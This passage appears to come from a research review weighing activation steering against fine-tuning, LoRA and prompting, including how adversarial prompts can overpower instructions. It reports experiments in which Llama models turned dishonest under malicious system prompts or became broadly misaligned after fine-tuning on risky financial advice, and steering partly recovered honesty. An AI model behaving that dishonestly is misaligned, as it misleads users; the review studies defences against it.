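As an idealised example, suppose training takes ten steps, each a tenth the size of one steering step, and their movements towards aligned answers add up to the full step. If the side effects of the ten steps are independent of one another, their squares add up to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 of the squared side effect of the steering step. Under a quadratic law, the loss would be a tenth as large. If all ten steps have the same side effects, the loss is the same as with steering. The advantage therefore comes from varying the direction of the steps, not from making them small. Training on ordinary tasks at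 the same time can also repair damage as it occurs, which a fixed vector can't do.

Wolf and colleagues leave this question to future work, and the available comparisons don't settle it. In SteerScope, LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights, changed Gemma 2 9B's answers much less than PSR did but reduced their relevance and fluency about as much. In the 2B model, LoRA reduced relevance and fluency less than PSR did, but again had a smaller effect. The LoRA training used only examples that expressed the concept, with no preference pairs and no ordinary tasks to protect other abilities. Siddique and colleagues found that fine-tuning Mistral 7B against bias reduced its MMLU accuracy almost to chance, a far larger loss than steering caused. These results show that narrow fine-tuning can damage a model's performance, but they don't test the broader kind that Wolf and colleagues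 have in mind.

### Control at run time

Wolf and colleagues defend steering by pointing out that developers can adjust its strength while the model runs. Conditional steering depends on this ability. It is a clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning but a smaller one over LoRA, because a developer can also scale LoRA's additions or switch them off for a single request.

Wolf and colleagues argue against prompting by repeating their earlier result that a long enough adversarial prompt can undo its effect, since later text can contradict an instruction. A user who can only send messages can't remove a steering vector, although an attack can still overpower one whose coefficient is too small.

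The honesty experiments in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* give this argument some support. Llama 3.3 70B scored 93 for honesty with an honest system prompt and 24 with a malicious one. Steering raised the score to between 62 and 77 with the malicious prompt still in place. The experiments did not compare steering with adding a second, honest instruction, so they don't show that steering was necessary.

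Steering also helped when fine-tuning, rather than a prompt, caused the misbehavior. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Its honesty score on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56% to 46%. Steering with a vector computed from the original model raised the score to 79% using the target method and 75% using the mirror method. Recovery was only partial on a broader test, where the share of misaligned answers fell from 41% to 24% with the target method and 21% with the mirror method.

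As with the GUISE prompts, nobody revised these malicious prompts against the steered model, so they don't test an attacker who adapts.
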